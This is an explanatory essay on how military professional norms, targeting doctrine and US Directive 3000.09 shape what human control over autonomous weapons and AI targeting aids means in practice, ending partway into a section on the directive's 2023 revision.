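# Military professional norms and the meaning of human control over autonomous weapons

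## What human control over a weapon means, and who decides it

Human control over weapons is the principle that people, not machines, should decide when armed forces use force and against whom. Diplomats have argued about it since the mid-2010s, mostly in United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, the international relations scholar Bode (2025) finds general agreement that humans must keep control but no agreement on how good that control has to be. She argues that the standard has so far come mostly from practice, as states have built and used partly automated weapons since the 1960s and whatever control their crews could manage came to count as enough.

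If she is right, the military profession decides much of what human control means. A minister can promise that a person will approve every strike, but officers write the procedures, train the operators and decide how long to look at the screen before approving one.

### A missile launcher, from first sighting to strike

Armed forces call the staff process behind a strike the targeting cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six phases: the commander sets objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; they work out which weapons or other means would have the wanted effect; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and fly the missions; and staff assess the results. Suppose an enemy has hidden a truck-mounted missile launcher in a wood near a main road. In the early phases, long before anybody sees the truck, analysts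 study the enemy's missile force as a system, and staff ask whether striking parts of it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war.

A missile depot can wait for the full process. Staff usually need 72 to 96 hours to build the daily order that sends aircraft to their targets, and the order then runs for 24 hours. A launcher that turned up this morning will have driven off by then, so it goes through a compressed version called dynamic targeting, which may have to finish within minutes. Officers call its six steps the "kill chain":

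1. Find. A drone's radar picks up a long vehicle at the edge of the wood. The drone is there because the commander's priorities sent it there.
2. Fix. Staff point other sensors at the vehicle to settle what it is (positive identification) and exactly where it stands.
3. Track. Someone keeps the vehicle in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
4. Target. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the list of places nobody may strike, check the rules of engagement, and ask for approval. This can be the longest step.
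5. Engage. Staff confirm that the vehicle is hostile and send the order to the crew that will fire.
6. Assess. Analysts look at the site again and advise whether to strike a second time.

The rules of engagement in the fourth step are orders that set out when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. Who holds that authority depends on the target. The crew normally holds it for strikes planned in the daily order. For a target that appears suddenly, the overall commander may delegate authority to the air commander, who may pass it down to the officer running the day's missions. Some politically sensitive targets need approval from above the overall commander. Human control is therefore spread across several people (analysts, a lawyer, a commander and a pilot), none of whom sees everything.

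These procedures are also changing. The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. The Air Force followed on 1 May with its own revision, which includes 50 revised definitions and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm (U.S. Air Force, *Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026).

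Software can be used at nearly every step. Image-recognition programs can find vehicle shapes in hours of drone video and identify one of them as a probable launcher. Software might also rank targets. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an unnamed US defence official described a possible use in which staff would give a generative AI system a list of targets and ask which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a product intended to recommend targets. Software can also guide the weapon over the last stretch, after the operator has lost the radio link.

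One program can do several of these jobs. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts data from many sensors on a digital map, and by March 2026 every US regional command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). US commanders insist that AI is meant to speed up the kill chain and not to control it, Schogol reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). But speed can affect human control. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. Unless the staff grows in proportion, each target gets less human attention.

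### Weapons that select and software that advises

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an officer selects a particular enemy launcher and the missile steers itself there. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon would search a wood and attack launchers by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon would do the same without needing anyone to watch.

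A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. It may identify a launcher in a wood and recommend an aircraft to hit it, but it is not a weapon and does not carry out the strike.

These categories are less clear in practice. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous partly because of a rule, which people could change without modifying the drone.

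The same article describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. US policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and a particular tank formation qualifies. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human approved the formation as a target, but in a sense it no longer exists. The US definition does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

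Much of the public debate uses simpler terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves, and "on the loop" if it will attack unless the person steps in. Both terms describe the person's role in the decision, but not what the person knows or has time to do. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes, with live video, a second sensor and a lawyer at hand, is in the loop, and so is one who sees a red box on a map and has four seconds to press a key.

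The second officer is plausible. In air defence, Bode writes, operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide. They may not understand how the system reaches its conclusions, and because it does most of the work, they can sit idle until they suddenly have to act. The problem is different with loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and crash into it. The anti-personnel models she examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Whoever launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, and the situation on the ground can change considerably before anyone has to decide on a strike.

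These problems also arise with decision-support systems, even though a person always takes the decision, because that person relies on a picture that software has assembled. If the program never flagged the clinic beside the wood, the commander can't take it into account. A fair objection is that commanders have always relied on pictures assembled by others, and that tired analysts miss clinics too. I think this is half right, because a commander can question an analyst and knows from experience how analysts go wrong, but may not know what to ask about software or where it tends to fail.

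CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists some of the situations in which AI fails. AI systems are prone to error when conditions differ from their training data, so a program trained on desert imagery may do badly in a forest. Enemy deception can also skew the data. Using AI to calculate where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, is far safer than using it to predict where the launcher's crew will drive next.

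### Three wordings for the same promise

Governments and campaigners have three main phrases for what they want from the people involved.

Campaigners and many scholars call for "meaningful human control", which means that a person must have enough information, time and power over an attack for the control to be real. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a particular human action, and the judgment required can vary with the weapon and the setting. Britain uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", the form of which depends on the system and how it is used. British policy presents this as a way of achieving meaningful human control.

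None of the three sets a number of seconds or a list of checks for the launcher. Meaningful human control comes closest, because it names the things to look for. The American phrase is deliberately open. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This makes sense, because a ship's crew with a missile coming at them has no time to discuss what to do, whereas a staff planning to hit a parked launcher near a village often does. But it also means that two officers may treat the same launcher very differently and both believe they have met the standard.

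A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, calls such formulations "siblings" because they rest on the same law of armed conflict, but argues that they imply different procedures, training and record-keeping. Forty-two states, not including Australia, backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

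Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when software labels a fuel tanker as a launcher and an officer approves the strike although the video shows a tanker. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when a launcher is in plain view but the software doesn't flag it and nobody responds.

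Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output when the machine is reliable enough to follow. For example, an officer who is sure that a tanker is a launcher might strike it even though the software has correctly identified it. Aversion can kill civilians just as automation bias can, so distrusting the machine is not necessarily the safe choice. Armed forces say they want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability.

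Calibration is difficult to see from outside. If a program is right about 95 launchers in 100, an officer who checks everything perfectly will approve 95 of its recommendations, and one who checks nothing will approve all 100. Their approval rates differ by only five cases, which may be impossible to identify until after the strikes. Reliability can also reduce vigilance. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

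### What officers bring to the decision

The law sets the outer limits. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, commanders must also prevent and repress violations by the people under their command. They can be responsible if they knew a violation was coming, or should have known from the information they had, and did nothing. Those articles concern human subordinates, so it is unclear whether they cover the commander who approved the tank formation as a target if the swarm later attacks unlawfully.

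Within the law, officers habitually delegate. Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The U.S. Air Force adopts this doctrine partly because an enemy may cut communications, and its targeting doctrine favors giving the authority to engage a sudden target to the command post with the best information. An officer trained this way might extend the same trust to a program with a better view of the battlefield, or might refuse, reasoning that a program, unlike a subordinate, cannot understand an intent or answer for the result.

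Which way the officer leans depends partly on professional norms, which are officers' shared expectations of what a competent and honourable officer does. Many of these expectations are unwritten. If the software reports a launcher with high confidence and the officer asks for a second sensor, colleagues may see the request as diligence or as dithering. Every officer in the room could probably say which, even though it isn't written in any directive.

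The Cove article describes a decision that neither doctrine nor habit covers. At 0247, an Australian officer receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, which gives it a confidence of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and thirty of those are for the legal adviser. With no procedure to follow, the officer improvises one, starting by asking the lawyer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The strike goes well, and the officer thinks about it for six months. The writer worries that the next officer in that position will improvise a different procedure.

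If governments leave the standard for human control open, officers fill it in themselves. The available evidence of how they do so consists of theories of the profession, written doctrine, what officers are taught and publish, surveys, controlled experiments, accident inquiries and reports from war.

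## Theories of why officers define control in their own way

When an officer approves a strike on a missile launcher after ninety seconds, the approval could be a considered decision, a rubber stamp, or the last signature on a decision that colleagues reached days before. Which description fits depends on where in the targeting cycle one expects to find human control, and the main theories place it at different points. They also predict different behavior from officers once software takes on some of the staff's work.

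### One judgment for each attack

Campaigners look for control at the moment of attack. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), in which Article 36, a British disarmament group, complained that the UK government had promised human control of weapons without defining it. The group set conditions for every individual attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information, including why this particular object is being treated as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people involved must be accountable for the outcome.

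Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turned the phrase into a theory. (Richard Moyes runs Article 36, and Heather Roff was then a researcher at Oxford.) They start from two premises. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't exercising control in any real sense. Some control is therefore necessary, and a button alone won't supply it. They propose four elements that would:

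- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. The officer knows, for instance, what the missile's sensor might mistake for a launcher.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the setting, including the clinic beside the wood.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and there is some way to intervene in time. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context.
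- Identifiable people are accountable for the result.

Article 36 (2016) gives the legal reason for requiring human judgment for each attack. The law of war addresses people, and Additional Protocol I places duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", including the duty to call it off if it turns out to be unlawful. A target is lawful only if striking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A person therefore has to judge each target at the time of the attack, and a machine may not move on to another attack without a new human judgment. Roff and Moyes add that a general's approval of the wider operation can't replace that judgment.

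Under this theory, control over the strike on the launcher lies in the "target" and "engage" steps. The officer knows what the truck is, where it stands, who is nearby and what the weapon will do, and orders the strike while all of that is still true. The officer has much less control over a loitering munition that searches the whole wood for hours. Article 36 argues that, in terrain of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search always reduce control.

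Nobody has settled how big an attack can be. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, and that its limits in space and time are open questions. The scattered tank formation could be one attack or a dozen. If officers call a whole afternoon's hunt a single attack, a single approval covers it. Article 36 fears this kind of stretching and wants a rule on human control to prevent it. But the people who plan attacks also decide where one ends and the next begins, so the theory leaves a good deal of discretion to the profession it tries to constrain.

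Some military lawyers doubt that "meaningful human control" adds anything. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that the law already requires combatants to gather information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects. In *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the ethics and law centre CERL, Roff has since argued that the American wording, "appropriate human judgment", means essentially the same as "meaningful human control". She also recalls that Moyes privately described the latter phrase, which was his, as a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. The phrase's openness was partly deliberate, which helps to explain why officers have so much left to define.

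### Control before the trigger

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong person. She attended targeting courses, observed exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross's (ICRC) law and policy blog, she describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon, a satellite-guided bomb. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis.

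This pilot looks uncomfortably like the person in Roff and Moyes's second premise. Yet the mission is routine, and diplomats generally assume that crewed aircraft are under human control. Ekelhof argues that many people share control at different points in the process, and that one should ask whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

Ekelhof (2018) describes those decisions in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. NATO staff vet the intelligence behind a proposed target. They then ask whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow the strike, and what would happen if they left the target alone. Staff and advisers present the target to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

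In the launcher case, Ekelhof would find control well before the "find" step. By then, political leaders have approved missile forces as a class of target, analysts have studied how those forces operate, and the commander has decided who may authorise a sudden strike. When the launcher appears, the duty officer applies those decisions in a hurry. Ekelhof's approach also draws attention to software that isn't part of any weapon. A US intelligence agency was developing a program to work out where a photograph was taken, and she notes that staff could use it to locate a launcher within minutes from a picture on social media. A rule about weapons wouldn't cover that program, even though its output might determine which launcher is destroyed.

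In line with this, CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that concentrating on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately.

The main reply is that early decisions become outdated. Article 36 points out that information becomes less accurate over time, as people enter or leave an area, and that the commander's intent may change. Staff who approved strikes on launchers on Monday didn't know that one would park beside a clinic on Thursday. Ekelhof's bombing mission is an easy case because its target, a compound, doesn't move.

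She acknowledges that targets and their surroundings change continually and that staff therefore have to keep updating their work. But if control depends on someone checking again shortly before the strike, her position is much closer to Article 36's. Her analysis also leaves out self-defence, where crews have no time for an elaborate process, so it offers little guidance on air defence. Sharing control has its own risk. The pilot trusts the planners to have chosen a lawful target, while the planners may trust the pilot to notice if something is wrong, which the pilot can't do on a night like that one.

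### A profession and its own work

Neither theory explains why officers would care who or what makes the decision, but the sociology of professions offers a reason. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that officers form a profession, as doctors and lawyers do, with expertise in managing violence, a responsibility to society and a shared identity that sets them apart from outsiders. Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* describes a bargain in his theory in which civilians decide policy and grand strategy but leave operational and tactical decisions to officers, who in return stay out of politics and obey.

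On this view, a minister decides whether to fight, and officers decide how, including how long to watch a truck before bombing it. This division of authority allows officers to define human control for themselves. US Army doctrine, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Views on the #Profession from the Professional*, describes a profession as "self-policing and relatively autonomous", with members who apply expert knowledge "as human expertise". An officer who accepts this definition has grounds for regarding a machine's choice of target as less than professional work.

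In *The system of professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete over jurisdiction, the right to treat a certain kind of problem as theirs. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge. According to a passage from Abbott in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), this knowledge lets a profession redefine its tasks, defend them from "interlopers" and take over new ones. Hairdressers can be licensed, but only a profession can argue that a problem is of a different kind than people had thought.

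If Abbott is right, officers might give up "find" and "fix" with little resistance, since few people join the army to watch drone video. They would defend the "target" step as the real work and call it judgment. They might also claim new work, such as testing the program and deciding when to rely on it. Their rivals would be the engineers and companies that build the software and choose its settings. Lacquement, a US Army officer writing in 2003, urged the Army's leaders to define the profession's expert knowledge and the jurisdictions in which it applies. Technology needn't shrink those jurisdictions. Huntington (1963), in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, observed that technology had made managing violence more skilled and complex.

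In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Morris Janowitz distinguished heroic leaders, who keep up the warrior tradition, from military managers, who run war as a large organisation. A manager might see a ranked list of launchers as ordinary staff work, while a heroic leader might resent it. If Janowitz's theory holds, officers in different headquarters would locate control at different steps.

These theories explain what officers say about control better than how they exercise it. An officer can write that human judgment is irreplaceable and still approve a target in four seconds at the end of a night shift. The profession also has an interest in claiming judgment as its own work, whether or not that judgment makes strikes more accurate.

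### Delegating to a person and to a program

Mission command has the opposite effect on officers because it makes delegation feel normal. A commander who keeps asking for details soon gets a reputation as a micromanager. Giving a program a task and checking only the result can feel like good command to someone trained that way.

In a 2014 paper that Roff and Moyes quote, the law professor Geoffrey Corn wanted autonomous weapons to be subordinate to "responsible command", as soldiers are. Roff and Moyes object that he doesn't show how to subordinate something that is neither a moral nor a legal agent.

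Suppose a captain has orders to destroy a missile launcher so that a brigade can cross a river safely the next day. She finds it parked against the wall of a clinic. Because she knows the purpose of the order, she can wait for the launcher to move, block the road, or call back and ask. A munition that carries only a stored profile of a launcher can do none of this. That difference may shrink, because a system that takes orders in ordinary language could infer a lot about what a commander wants. How reliably it does so depends on its engineering and will change over time.

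Accountability is harder to engineer because a program can't be punished. If the captain hits the clinic, a court martial can try her, and knowing this affects how she behaves beforehand. Her commander may also be liable, but only if the commander had effective control over her. Roff has suggested comparing advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to detect mines and divers. A court would not try the animal but could hold its handler responsible for failing to train it properly. In their joint paper, she and Moyes recommend treating the weapon as a tool, so that responsibility stays with whoever ordered the attack. This is simpler than Corn's analogy, but it doesn't resolve the case of a commander who was reckless and intended no crime. They say international law has no framework for that case.

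Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warn in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to attack a large number of wrong targets. Every copy of a faulty program may misjudge the same kind of truck along the whole front, rather than the single truck a poor captain misjudges.

The analogy between software and a subordinate works for one part of command, delegation within limits. Roff notes that US doctrine distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. A commander can impose both on a machine with a boundary on the map, a time limit and a list of permitted targets. The analogy therefore supports giving software a narrow task with hard limits. It gives much less support for handing over discretion, which is the purpose of mission command.

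### When practice moves the line

Horowitz and Scharre derive their own standard partly from how armed forces use weapons today. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to act lawfully. Designers must test the weapon, and operators must train on it, so that people can control it effectively. By this standard, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and computers. That seems sensible, because few air forces would accept a definition that condemned most modern air combat. But this approach ties the standard to existing practice, which changes.

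In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) define norms broadly as standards of appropriateness and argue that armed forces create them through "patterned ways of doing things" as well as through treaties. Norms that come from practice can form without anyone debating them or writing them down. Their main example is the armed drone, which no treaty prohibits. Once some states had drones, they came to see targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, a significant departure from earlier views.

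The same could happen with the launcher. A unit might begin by studying each suspected launcher for ten minutes and checking it with a second sensor. After several hundred approvals and no known mistakes, its officers take two minutes, although no directive has changed. A lieutenant who arrives the following year learns to do the job in two minutes and thinks ten is needlessly slow. On this theory, control occurs wherever in the kill chain crews habitually stop to think, and that pause can get shorter, because no step is the natural place for control.

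Bode and Huelss's history of weapons shows that norms don't always follow practice. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them, but they banned blinding lasers before the lasers became fully operational. Practice can also tighten a standard, as when an air force bombs a hospital by mistake and adds another check. The theory is better at explaining that norms change than at predicting whether they will become stricter or looser. It also risks becoming circular, because if whatever officers do counts as the norm, no behaviour could contradict the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would need to find officers accepting something their profession used to reject. Bode and Tom Watts have looked for such shifts in air defence.

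### Losing the skill, or never seeing the choice

Officers might also keep their standards but lose the ability to meet them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. She argues that moral judgment takes practice, and that soldiers may lose the skill if machines take over the tasks that give them that practice.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make a similar case from inside the profession in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They rely on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by deliberating repeatedly. An officer who routinely accepts the software's recommendations forms a habit of accepting them instead of deliberating. The officer's judgment could therefore get worse even if the software is more accurate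 than the officer and improves the strikes.

Ringquist and Thompson argue that losing skill matters even if AI makes strikes better, because commanders will sometimes have to work without AI and nobody can list in advance every detail that might matter morally. The second reason is stronger. Armies have let plenty of old skills go, and few gunners miss calculating trajectories by hand, but a gunner can check a trajectory against a known formula, and no such formula exists for how much a clinic matters. Still, Ringquist and Thompson don't measure any loss of skill, and they explicitly decline to judge whether it affected the Israeli officers who used AI targeting in Gaza. They also warn that an officer who habitually ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

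For the launcher, this theory puts control at the "target" step but traces it to the officer's formation. The officer notices the clinic because of years of exercises in which nobody pointed such places out. So on this theory, staff should train both with and without AI.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) looks earlier in the kill chain. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes workflows in which software determines which options reach the commander. For example, the screen shows a box around one truck but not a second launcher deeper in the wood, the possibility that the truck is a fuel tanker, or the option of watching the road and waiting. The commander can still approve or refuse, but can no longer choose among alternatives. Talbert argues that mission command doctrine misses this problem because it specifies who may decide and assumes that they can see their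 options.

He insists that this isn't automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight. The distinction is useful but a little too sharp, because what he describes partly overlaps with the errors of omission that Kahn and colleagues describe, in which nobody responds because no alert came. The difference is whether the officer could have found the missing option by looking. Better training might help if the second launcher is visible in the raw video, but it won't if the officer only ever receives the software's shortlist.

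Talbert's evidence is a single exercise, which he offers as an illustration rather than proof. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a role-player, who left through a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's feed a low priority and ranked higher-confidence matches elsewhere above it. After data from another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's walk. The system had not malfunctioned, but the analyst recovered the missing option only because the other sensor had prompted a search and the original footage was still available.

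In the launcher case, control under this theory lies at the "find" and "fix" stages, with whoever decides what the software must display. Talbert proposes that officers record their own judgment before seeing the software's confidence score, and that they explain each strike in one sentence. Both measures could slow a careless approval, but neither would reveal an option the software didn't show. He recognises this and wants doctrine to specify when systems must show competing explanations, other targets or their own uncertainty. That would take time, and he accepts that there often isn't enough in missile defence.

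### What officers should do if each theory is right

Mission command and the triage trap both suggest that officers will defer, approving whatever appears on the screen. Approval rates alone won't reveal this deference, so researchers would have to plant mistakes, such as a fuel tanker labeled as a launcher, and see who catches them. To test for the triage trap, they would need to hide a better option and see whether anyone looks for it.

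Huntington and Abbott give reasons to expect that officers will readily let software sort drone video but resist letting it recommend strikes, even if it is equally accurate at both. Janowitz would expect this resistance to vary with an officer's branch and career. If officers drop their objections once they see good accuracy figures, those objections probably didn't come from professional pride.

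If they work, Article 36's conditions and Ekelhof's targeting process should produce calibrated trust. But officers can calibrate their trust only if they learn which strikes went wrong. Ekelhof reports that assessment after air strikes is often limited to whether the bomb hit its aim point, and that civilian harm may not be apparent without an investigation on the ground. Calibrated trust should therefore be more common in training, where instructors know the right answers, than in war.

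A slow lowering of the standard would be the hardest to detect because it could take years, too long for a one-day experiment to capture. Bode and Huelss's theory and moral deskilling both allow for it, but the evidence for each would differ. If the norm has moved, officers will defend a two-minute review as proper, whereas officers whose skills have eroded may still ask for ten minutes and then fail to notice the clinic when the software is off.

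## The United States: what the directive and its revisions require

How much officers must decide for themselves depends on what their government has written down. In the United States, most of that is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against weapons that work without meaningful human control, no other country had published anything as detailed at the time. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is 24 pages long, and the public debate is mostly about one sentence in it.

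### A sentence about design

That sentence requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Read literally, it obliges developers to make that judgment possible but doesn't oblige commanders or operators to exercise it.

Other clauses govern officers' conduct. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The closest the directive comes to requiring officers to think is in the AI ethics principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and copied into the 2023 text. Under these principles, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop or use AI. All three provisions depend on the word "appropriate". The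 glossary defines terms as obscure as "state transition matrix" but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

The glossary is more helpful on what counts as autonomous, and its semi-autonomous category is wide. A weapon can find vehicles, track them, identify them as launchers, rank them and choose when to fire, and still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets it engages. The operator may choose a particular formation of tanks, but choosing "any tank of this model" is too broad to meet that condition.

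Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them, also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile's category therefore depends partly on the crew's procedures. A crew that fired the same missile into a wood full of different kinds of vehicles would arguably have used an autonomous weapon.

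The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The 2023 version added an exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to cover most decision-support software. The directive applies to a program inside a drone that ranks launchers for the operator, but probably not to a similar program that ranks them on a staff officer's screen, even though the commander may see only that ranking before approving the strike.

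The gap has attracted attention since US forces used AI to help find targets in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands munitions. This would close only part of the gap, because software that merely recommends a target still wouldn't qualify. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An analyst quoted in the article calls that a "big change".

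### Tests, screens and training

The directive sets much more exact requirements for the weapon than for the people who use it. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone searching a wood for missile launchers, for example, would need a boundary around the wood and a time limit on its search. If the software changes after the weapon enters service, testers must check that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies this requirement to changes caused by machine learning as well.

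The operator's screen must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must show the system's status, and the operator must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive relies on the military profession to train operators. Each service must certify that its operators have learned enough about a weapon, its doctrine and its procedures to exercise appropriate levels of judgment with it. The service must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, including what an enemy might do to it. But the directive sets no syllabus, pass mark or minimum number of hours, so each service largely writes the standard its own operators must meet.

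### From the phrase to the duty officer

The directive also makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, responsible for publishing doctrine on joint forces' use of these weapons. Several layers of such documents lie between the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a lieutenant who has to apply it to a particular truck, and they mostly cover authority and procedure.

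The Air Force's targeting doctrine gives an idea of the result. It sets rules on who may approve a strike on a target that appears suddenly and what staff must check first. An appropriate level of judgment then becomes a level in the chain of command, and mission command tends to move the decision lower in that chain.

This translation has advantages. A captain who couldn't look up what counts as "appropriate" can look up whether a strike near a village needs a colonel's approval, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the colonel gave it. But the translation loses the quality of the judgment. A checklist can require the officer to confirm that the truck is hostile and to consult the list of protected places. If the clinic beside the wood opened last month and nobody has added it to the list, the officer can complete every item without noticing the clinic.

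### The senior review

Senior Pentagon officials must approve some weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

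Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is the obvious case.
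- Similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

A drone that searches a wood and attacks launchers by itself fits none of these, so it needs both approvals. The first exemption deserves the most scrutiny because it depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, would be exempt if the Pentagon intended to use it only with an operator choosing each target. Regional commanders would then need new approval to use it as an autonomous weapon or modify it into one. They would be under pressure to break that rule if jamming cut the radio link and the drone could complete the attack on its own.

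The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version excluded the legal review from any waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Nobody has to be in the loop

In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and said that Directive 3000.09 takes the same position (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

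The phrase "in the loop" doesn't occur in the 2023 text of the directive. The text defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further intervention, and lays out how to get one approved. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service describes that category as "human out of the loop" and points out that US policy does not prohibit it, "contrary to a number of news reports".

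On a charitable reading, "critical operational decisions" include the decision to launch, so a person is always in the loop in the loose sense that somebody activates the weapon. The official may also have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports that US forces have deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. Even if that is current practice, no rule requires it, so it could change without a rule change. A member of the public who read the official's statement would reasonably think that a person approves each target, which the directive doesn't guarantee.

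### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, called it "not a major policy change". He was right about human judgment, since the central sentence is almost identical in both versions, but there are more interesting changes in the text around it.

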